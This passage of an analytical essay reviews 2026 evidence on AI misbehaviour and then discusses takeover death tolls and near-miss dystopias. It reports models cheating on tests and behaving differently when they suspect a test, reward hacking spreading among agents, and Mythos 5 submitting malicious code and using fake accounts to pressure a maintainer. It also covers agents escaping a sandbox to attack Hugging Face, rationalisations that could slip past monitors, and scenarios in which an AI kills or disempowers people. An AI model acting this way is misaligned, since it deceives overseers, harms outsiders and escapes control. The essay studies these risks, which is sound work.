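A low score may also partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls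 the results very tentative. On peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score, so a model's cheating rate evidently depends on the tasks used to measure it.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models whose weights are public, using written scenarios that covered reward hacking, deception and several other risks. The researchers detected risky behaviour in 14% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations showed much less of it, which the researchers suggest may be because the models recognise tests.

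People or other language models usually detect the cheating by reading transcripts, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting shortcuts and using software to detect when an agent takes them.

### Acting against a judgement the model can state

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five cheated without being prompted to. AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. When testers asked the models about their actions afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.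 The models may have failed to see the problem or failed to admit it.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

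AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reported that AISI thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Unlike the boat, which had an easy legitimate course but found something better, Mythos 5 may have had nothing legitimate left to try.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the incident resulted from a factual mistake and is weak evidence about its goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer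 was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack worked far better, though the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

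This is a controlled demonstration that a model can state what its users would want and still do something else. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

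It is also close to what Bostrom predicted in reply to Loosemore, except that Bostrom's AI knows its makers would object and is indifferent, whereas Mythos 5 tended to find reasons why there was nothing to object to. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

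A pure maximiser would have had no reason to make these excuses, so they suggest that training gave the model some aversion to harming people, which its pursuit of the task then overrode. This is uncertain because a model's written reasoning may not show what causes its behaviour, and the researchers had no detailed information about its training. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so many offered no excuse to examine.

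The same researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each gave a model a cybersecurity challenge, a permitted target and a record of failed attempts.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
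| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so its 0% rate is arguably less reassuring than Claude Opus 5's 1%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly reasoned that the results of its commands were fabricated.

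### Consistent aims and inconsistent errors

A paperclip maximiser pursues the same goal every time. Whether present systems have goals in that sense is doubtful, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure it. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, which remains however often it repeats the task. Variance is the scatter around that average. Incoherence here is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0, and a model whose errors are all scatter has an incoherence of 1.

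In tests of 2025 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but failures were also more incoherent in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

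Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the paperclip story is a poor model of how capable AI will fail. They think this conclusion makes research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important.

However, their measure compares separate runs, and a failure can vary between runs while being purposeful within one. Suppose a run scores 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not, and a fraction *p* of runs are acceptable. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is 1 − *p*. Incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is therefore *p*, so a rare catastrophe would count as almost entirely incoherent even if it were carefully planned. In AISI's original test, 34 of 43 runs stayed within scope, so by this calculation 79% of the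 error was incoherent. Yet the worst run contained a sustained attack in which the fake accounts and the malicious code served the same goal.

High variance and the effect of context do both count against a fixed final goal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' submissions. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no submissions on display, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This suggests that the agents had not merely learned the trick from the teammate.

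An agent whose only final goal was a high score should not need to see a teammate cheat before trying it on a new problem. These agents seem to respond to cues about what is normal or acceptable. That makes them less like the single-minded systems in the catalogues, though perhaps no easier to control.

Models do show a recurring tendency to put the assigned task ahead of everything the task leaves out. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic found biased reasoning about whether Claude was on the real internet, and recklessness, which it defines as being willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". The narrow goal in such cases comes from the prompt and changes with the next one. These studies do not show a model carrying one such goal from task to task and gathering resources for it.

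### Whether the failures stay repairable

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of them and as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Only 6% of the reports concern reward hacking, while 43% concern overeager agents that did more than they were asked to do. The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to report dramatic failures.

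People have also been able to find out what happened. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of more serious cases, includes five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review, but none in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. In the AISI case, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and AISI has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

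The largest incident of 2026 was harder to contain. Faisal recounts that in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Breaking out of confinement for the sake of a score is the kind of instrumental behaviour that the catalogues predict. The goal was still limited, and the episode ended with Hugging Face disclosing the attack and OpenAI confirming its part in it.

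The finding most relevant to superintelligence is that a system can understand an instruction and still not follow the intention behind it. This weakens the hope that greater intelligence alone will fix misspecified objectives. The evidence does not support the rest of the paperclip story, because no system described here had an open-ended final goal or the power to keep people from intervening. It also does not confirm the theorems of Marklund and colleagues, which concern agents that optimise a fixed objective.

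It is disputed whether failures will remain repairable. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attempted far fewer attacks in AISI's scenarios, and a plain prohibition stopped most attacks even in Mythos 5. But several models held back mainly because an attack was too difficult, and difficulty would deter a more capable model less often. The Decoder reports that AISI also warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same, since better models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. Motivated reasoning can also hide failures, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may not flag bad behavior that the model has rationalized. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

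The most useful evidence would be the rate at which models misbehave when misbehaving is easy and they do not suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish this rate for Anthropic's newer models, because those models suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did. The newer models' low attack rates might come from better values or from being better at guessing when they were being tested.

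## Whether people would survive an AI indifferent to them

If an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, killing people is not a goal in itself, so the common assumption that everyone would die needs an argument. Evidence from present systems can't settle the question, because none of them has come close to taking over the world.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works at that AI safety organisation, separates three ways in which people might die:

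- The takeover itself. Killing many people may help the AI to win power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many.
- Industrial expansion. The AI's industry might boil the oceans, or consume the living world for energy and materials, until nobody could live on the planet.
- Goals that concern people. The AI might want people dead, or want to alter them so much that the change amounts to killing them. Training could instil such a goal because people feature so heavily in it.

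Greenblatt does not count cases where AIs acquire power from people through deals the AIs largely honour as takeovers. His figures are all conditional on a takeover, so they are not estimates of how likely one is.

### Why indifference would be fatal

The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares sets out the basic case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He starts from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need neither love nor hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

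Living things also store energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Extra energy would let the AI spread sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise pass out of range as the universe expands. The AI could use the living world as well as the Sun and the asteroids, which people often point out offer far more. It would harvest living things as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used, and it would also take the Sun's output, which would leave the Earth to freeze.

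The energy in the biosphere is probably the least important part of this argument. By Soares's own figure, it equals about ten days of sunlight, and the AI could collect it only once.

A more practical reason for an AI to kill people is that they have just shown they can build a superintelligence, and might build a rival. Soares thinks dismantling humanity would be easier than monitoring it forever. He also considers the objection that people have not wiped out cows, and replies that cows survive because nobody can yet rearrange their matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply once people had cars, and many of the remaining horses are kept because people like them.

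Greenblatt accepts the central claim. If AIs held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep people alive, he expects everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industry.

### The price of a little sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes the argument, made by some people who favour rapid AI development, that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Viewed from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that share of its energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault does not give people $77 just because they want it. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, an AI would need a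 reason to give up even a tiny share of its energy.

An AI that did want to keep people alive would need very little of the solar system's energy. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky expects competition to produce one, because a developer whose AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that training on hard problems teaches persistence. OpenAI's o1 model was taking a hacking test when the computer it had to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, launched a new copy of the target and had it print the secret file. Like the more recent incidents,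 this is evidence of persistence in an assigned task, which is very different from a permanent desire for energy.

Perhaps people could trade their work for sunlight. The usual argument for this is the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

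| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Although Freedonia is faster at both jobs, trade saves both countries time. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's land would save it ten, and Freedonia cared only about its own hours, it would seize the land.

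*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that the theory of comparative advantage identifies who should do which task to produce the most, but doesn't guarantee that the pay for that task will be enough to live on. Even if horses could still do some job relatively well after the car arrived, that work did not always cover the cost of feeding them.

### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Nearly all of that gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month.

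If keeping humans alive took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would pay much more than that to protect the environment, to help aliens, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that AIs won't care at all about the civilisation that made them.

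Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. He considered complete indifference a less likely cause than any of the following: AIs at war with each other might grab whatever they could, a fairly weak AI might have to kill people in order to win, or an AI might have some other preference that people obstruct, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre. War would also make kindness riskier, because a month's delay that hardly matters to AI civilisation as a whole could make one competitor lose everything.

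Soares answered that his essay was only about an utterly indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he would not count it as survival if the AI built an optimised imitation of them. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. Such an AI would repeat the smile maximiser's mistake on a much smaller scale, using a billionth of its resources to make something that resembles people while the actual people die.

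Soares also said he was not confidently ruling out every small future for humanity, such as life on an asteroid turned into a computer or in an alien zoo. He and Christiano therefore disagree much more about how likely training is to produce an indifferent AI, and about what would count as caring, than about what an indifferent AI would do.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, but they are useful because most steps have a number that a reader can replace.

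His broad definition of death includes changing someone without consent into an extremely different person, and copying someone's mind into a computer (uploading) if that person would object even after reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die, in this sense, within 300 years.

He first estimates the resources an AI would give up by sparing people. Moving them into shelters or avoiding the worst environmental damage would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

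The estimate for industrial expansion then has four steps:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because somebody else pays it.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or locked in an industrial race with other AIs, or it might simply never get round to such a tiny priority. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%, in which the motive exists and is enough.
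3. There is a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would usually overcome those obstacles, so Greenblatt lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the 70% to about 72%.
4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which helps people a little more.

He estimates about a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. On average, he expects expansion to kill about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, other scenarios in which most people die for about 7, and scenarios with fewer deaths for about 7.

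| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Kills 30% of people on average |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | Kills 25% of people on average |
| Goals that concern people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that 35% of people die. The average death toll is therefore 25% + (0.75 × 35%), or about 51%, which he rounds to 50%.

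He doesn't show how he reaches the 35%, but his other figures roughly support it. Setting extinction aside, they imply that expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21% and hostile goals up to 4%. If the three causes are independent, together they kill about 37%.

Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disagreed most sharply about the takeover itself. Greenblatt had based his argument partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. Several commenters replied that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want subjects to rule. One added that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have good reason to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots. Greenblatt answered that mass killing can provoke a stronger response, and that an AI able to build up power gradually may do better without it. He also questioned whether killing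 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%.

In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Levin argues that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill an intermediate share of humanity, so an average death toll of 50% does not mean that half would probably die. Levin puts the average at about 89%. If people saw the oceans heating up, they would fight, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Defences such as hospitals and armies also tend to hold until they fail all at once. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share.

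The airliner comparison illustrates the idea but is not evidence about AI. The point about resistance is more persuasive, though it applies mainly while people can still threaten the AI. In Greenblatt's account of industrial expansion, the AI already has effectively all the power, and people may no longer be able to resist.

### Slight caring and slight shares

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a more basic problem, which is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. If the AI had to give up one galaxy to spare the Earth, it would lose a tiny fraction of what it owns, but that galaxy would still contain a hundred billion stars, and the AI may prefer to use them for something else.

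Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and must give up one to spare humanity. If it values each galaxy at 1 and humanity at 0.9, it will let people die. Now suppose its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the number of galaxies. Losing one galaxy then lowers its satisfaction by about 0.000000001, so it will spare humanity even if it values people at only 0.00000001. Whether humanity survives depends much more on the form of the AI's preferences than on how strongly it cares about people.

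Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns. He uses "slight caring" to mean a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He would call what the commenter describes a slight preference. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare people. But he said that humans often have other kinds of motive, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

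This answers the accusation of a logical error, but it makes the 85% harder to defend because the AI now has to care in one particular way. The commenter thought that way of caring was a poor fit for AIs trained with reinforcement learning. Current models provide little evidence on this. Mythos 5 seemed to have some aversion to harming people, which Greenblatt's argument requires, but it put its assigned task first.

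The other possible motive is trade. An AI might meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans, or it might bargain with agents it can never observe, with each side acting on a prediction of the other (acausal trade). Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence, humanity should simulate many worlds in which an AI takes over, and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that spares its people. An AI that had taken over the real world could not tell whether it was in such a simulation. If it wanted only planets, giving up the Earth would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being simulated exceeded one in eleven. Soares objects that successful civilisations may be too rare to provide the reward, may not know what each AI wants, and may prefer to keep the planets for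 themselves. Matolcsi answers the last objection by promising to hand over the planets.

Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on trade. In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at only about 35%. He gave a 75% chance that trade would supply the motive, provided that the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different result. For a reader who finds such trade fanciful, the 85% in the first step becomes 35%, and the chance that a sufficient motive exists falls from about 72% to 30%. By the time of that comment, Greenblatt had become somewhat less optimistic, and put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%.

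### An AI that can trade or steal

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what an AI would do if it gave no weight to human welfare but people still produced something it wanted. In the model, the AI wants paperclips and needs zinc to make them. People own the zinc, and the AI can either buy it or steal it.

The AI gains E from trading and S from stealing, and loses P if it steals and people punish it. S is greater than E because a thief doesn't pay. People lose H if they let a theft pass, and C if they take the zinc back and punish the AI. They will punish theft only if C is less than H. In that case, the AI foresees the punishment and trades.

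Thompson then makes people's position steadily worse.

| Situation | What the AI does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs less than the harm |
| The AI is too strong to punish, but people can flee to rival AIs | Takes part of their output | The AI is patient |
| One AI rules and nobody can flee | Taxes their output | The AI is patient |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | The AI is patient |

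When the AI is too strong to punish but can return for more, its choice is between taking everything at once and taking a moderate amount T in every period. Stealing everything gains S now but only a smaller amount s in each later period, because people either leave or stop producing much. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI puts on a gain one period from now compared with the same gain today. The AI will hold back if

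δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI holds back as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. The AI never trades in these two situations, since taking part of the output for nothing is always better for it.

If the AI has only one chance, people can protect themselves by producing no more than they need to live on. This leaves nothing worth stealing, so an AI that wants more zinc has to pay people before they will make it. The AI will pay if the discounted value of the trade is at least what it would gain by ignoring people. It therefore trades when people can credibly threaten to punish theft or stop producing.

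The model's weakest assumption is that human output stays valuable. The AI can take zinc from people but cannot take over the mines and replace the people with machines. Thompson defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that the AI has better uses for its processing power than mundane work. But a worker can have a comparative advantage and still produce less than the AI could with the land and energy that keep the worker alive.

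An AI's patience no longer protects people once it can replace them. Suppose it can collect 6 from people in each period, starting now, or pay 20 now for machines that produce 7 in every later period. An AI with a discount factor δ of 0.5 would lose by buying the machines. One with a δ of 0.99 values the permanent tax at 600 and the machines at 673, net of their price, so it replaces the people.

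Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people might bribe it to limit the damage it does. It is hard to see what they could offer. Thompson's model seems most useful for a period when AIs are already powerful but still depend on human workers and factories. Soares expects that period to end when an AI can turn the matter in people's bodies into something more useful to it than a trading partner.

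### Survival without power

People who survived on these terms could still have lost control of their future. An AI with only a slight motive to preserve them might keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans, since preserving the Earth takes more resources than preserving its inhabitants. Greenblatt notes that humanity would be disempowered even without extinction, and that the future would probably be much worse. In Thompson's model, people under a single dominant AI pay a tax they have no say in. Thompson extends the reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough.

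People who survived might live well, as in scenarios where an AI manages humanity like a zoo, and still be permanently disempowered. Their safety would depend on whether they remained useful to the AI or took few resources to keep alive, and they could not make it keep any promise.

Partly for this reason, Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does about AI. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and cares a great deal about whether humanity goes on to build a flourishing civilisation. Another commenter on Soares's essay thought the number mattered because most people care more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies, so a warning of near-certain death would mislead them if the real danger were a loss of power.

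## Dystopias and suffering under nearly right goals

An AI that spared people because they were useful, or out of slight kindness, would still have a goal mostly about something else. The catalogues also include AIs whose goals are about people but mistaken, which Turchin and Denkenberger collect under "failures of benevolent AI". In a few of their examples, everyone still dies. For instance, the AI might come to believe in an afterlife and kill people to send them to paradise, or decide that a small chance of infinite future suffering justifies killing everybody now. In most of the others, people or beings very like them survive, and explaining what has gone wrong takes more argument.

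### Four kinds of dystopia

| Outcome | What the AI achieves | What its objective leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced contentment | People register as happy | Whether they have anything to be happy about, and whether they agreed |
| Protective captivity | People stay unharmed | Freedom, including the freedom to take risks |
| Replacement | Something goes on behaving like people | Conscious experience, and the particular people who had it |
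| Value lock-in | The world follows the values people hold now | The chance to discover that those values are mistaken |

An AI that enforces contentment might stimulate people's brains or redesign them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it could make people happier, more capable and less aggressive, but also more alike and easier to control, and that love or creativity might disappear in the process. The case is harder to judge if the AI leaves people some free will and gives them effective brain-stimulation devices, which they choose to use all day. Their freedom then seems to depend on whether they can change their minds. Someone who can put the device away for a month, think about it and then go back to it has kept control. If the device also removes the wish to think about it, the person makes no further free choices about using it after the first.

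Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" depicts protective captivity. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid anything dangerous, and they operate on the brains of people who are unhappy about this. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that keeps people in jail-like conditions to prevent physical injury. They add that an AI might protect every individual but destroy small groups and organisations, even though most human values are social.

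A harder case is an AI that forbids only one thing, such as making a virus that could kill billions. Most people would accept that rule. But an AI whose objective counts only injuries has no reason to stop there, because banning ladders, kitchen knives and mountaineering would also prevent some injuries. The fault is that the objective gives no weight to freedom, and one sign of this is that people cannot repeal the rules.

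People can also lose their purpose without any rules restricting them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "ikigai risks" for futures in which people are safe and comfortable but have no purpose because nobody needs anything they do. It suggests that people might respond by creating artificial constraints that keep humans relevant, or by finding new kinds of purpose in working with AI.

In Turchin and Denkenberger's replacement scenario, the AI copies people into computers, but the copies experience nothing. Because they behave like the originals, an objective that scores behaviour would count them as a complete success. Turchin and Denkenberger think this scenario could well happen if the AI has no experiences itself or if its makers deny that such experiences exist.

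Uncertainty about consciousness makes replacement harder to judge. Suppose an AI could replace eight billion people with eight trillion cheerful copies, and there is a 1% chance that the copies are conscious. The expected number of conscious lives would be 80 billion, ten times the original number. An AI that maximised this number would make the replacement, despite a 99% chance of leaving a world in which nobody feels anything. Even if the copies turned out to be conscious, the objective would have given no weight to the deaths of the people they replaced.

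Some people may want a replacement of this kind. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people who work on AI lean towards maximising total well-being across all sentient beings. It says they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs, and warns that they might risk human extinction to create it.

### Fixing present values

Value lock-in is the least obviously bad of the four, since the AI does what people now think is right. Turchin and Denkenberger's example is an AI that adopts a limited interpretation of human values and stops those values from evolving. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) argues that aligning powerful AI with society's current values would risk preserving and amplifying "our present moral blind spots".

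A nearly right goal could plausibly overlook the treatment of animals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. The Center for Reducing Suffering worries that AI could make animal suffering more intense, larger in scale or impossible to reverse.

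*Eutopia is Scary* notes that values have changed since the 16th century, when setting a cat on fire was a popular entertainment, and argues that even a very good future would shock people alive today in some way. If that is right, an AI that blocked everything its makers found shocking would block some improvements.

Making a value permanent is harder to object to when the value seems plainly right, as with a ban on torture. The short story *The Simplest Good* gives a reason to make at least a few values permanent. Its AIs start from a written constitution and extend it case by case, a design meant to avoid both lock-in and drift. They end factory farming, then campaign against harvesting plants, and one of them halts a cancer study out of concern for the cultured cells. Eventually they conclude that consciousness itself is suffering and begin freezing all matter at absolute zero, citing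 precedent at every step. One reader commented that they weren't sure the AI was wrong. A permanent rule against ending human life would have stopped the AIs.

The case against lock-in is therefore strongest as a case against fixing all of an AI's values. An AI that worked out better values for itself would not be safe by default. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI looking for the values all cultures share might settle on those of tribal societies, which could include pleasure in killing and war.

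### Whether enforced happiness is bad

Suppose an AI has sedated everyone, and they feel content throughout their long lives, never suffering or wanting to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with this.

For a hedonist, well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. If these people really feel good, their lives are going well, possibly better than most lives today. A hedonist can object to some versions, since sedation may produce calm rather than pleasure, and a brain that registers as happy on some instrument may not be happy. But a hedonist cannot count the loss of freedom or achievement as bad in itself. And if only pleasure matters, there is no reason to keep human beings once something else can produce it more efficiently.

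The best-known reply is the experience machine, a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine can give you any experiences you like, and while you are in it you believe they are real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and inferred that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person. On this view, the sedated population has lost most of what matters, though its members will never notice.

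Reluctance to plug in is weaker evidence than it first seems. People may be reluctant partly because they doubt the machine would work and partly because they are attached to the lives they already have. Someone who learned that they had lived their whole life in the machine might not want to leave, which would be odd if contact with reality mattered more than anything else.

The sedated people's approval is no evidence that the AI acted well, because they would say they were glad whatever it had taken from them. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* tests instead for what people would prefer on reflection and without drugs. That seems fairer, though a committed hedonist would ask why a sober opinion should outweigh a lifetime of pleasure.

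Uncertainty about whether hedonism is true is itself a reason to avoid permanent sedation. People who wait can still sedate themselves later if they conclude that hedonism is true, though they will have missed some pleasure while deciding. A population that is already sedated cannot find out that it is false. A hedonist who is certain will regard the delay as pure loss, but one with even moderate doubts has something to gain from it.

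The comparison matters too. Contented sedation looks terrible beside a free and flourishing civilisation, and mild beside a world full of people in pain.

### The near-miss argument

None of the four dystopias has to contain much suffering, whereas s-risks involve astronomical amounts of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into three classes. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when a civilisation forces vast numbers of digital minds to do its computing. Agential s-risks involve somebody who wants the suffering, or who uses it as a threat. Natural s-risks involve suffering that occurs without anyone's involvement, for instance among wild animals on other planets.

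*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) describes s-risks as comparable to extinction in severity and probability, while the Center's guide describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction. Both could be right if less extreme s-risks account for most of the probability.

The essayist Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that some of the worst outcomes could come from AIs whose goals are almost right. He credits David Althaus with explaining the idea in 2014. Most possible goals have nothing to do with minds, so an AI that pursued one of them would have little reason to create beings that can suffer. An AI that cares about people might create enormous numbers of them, or of creatures like them. If its idea of what is good for them is slightly wrong, it could make all of them miserable, and they will stay miserable if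 nobody can correct it.

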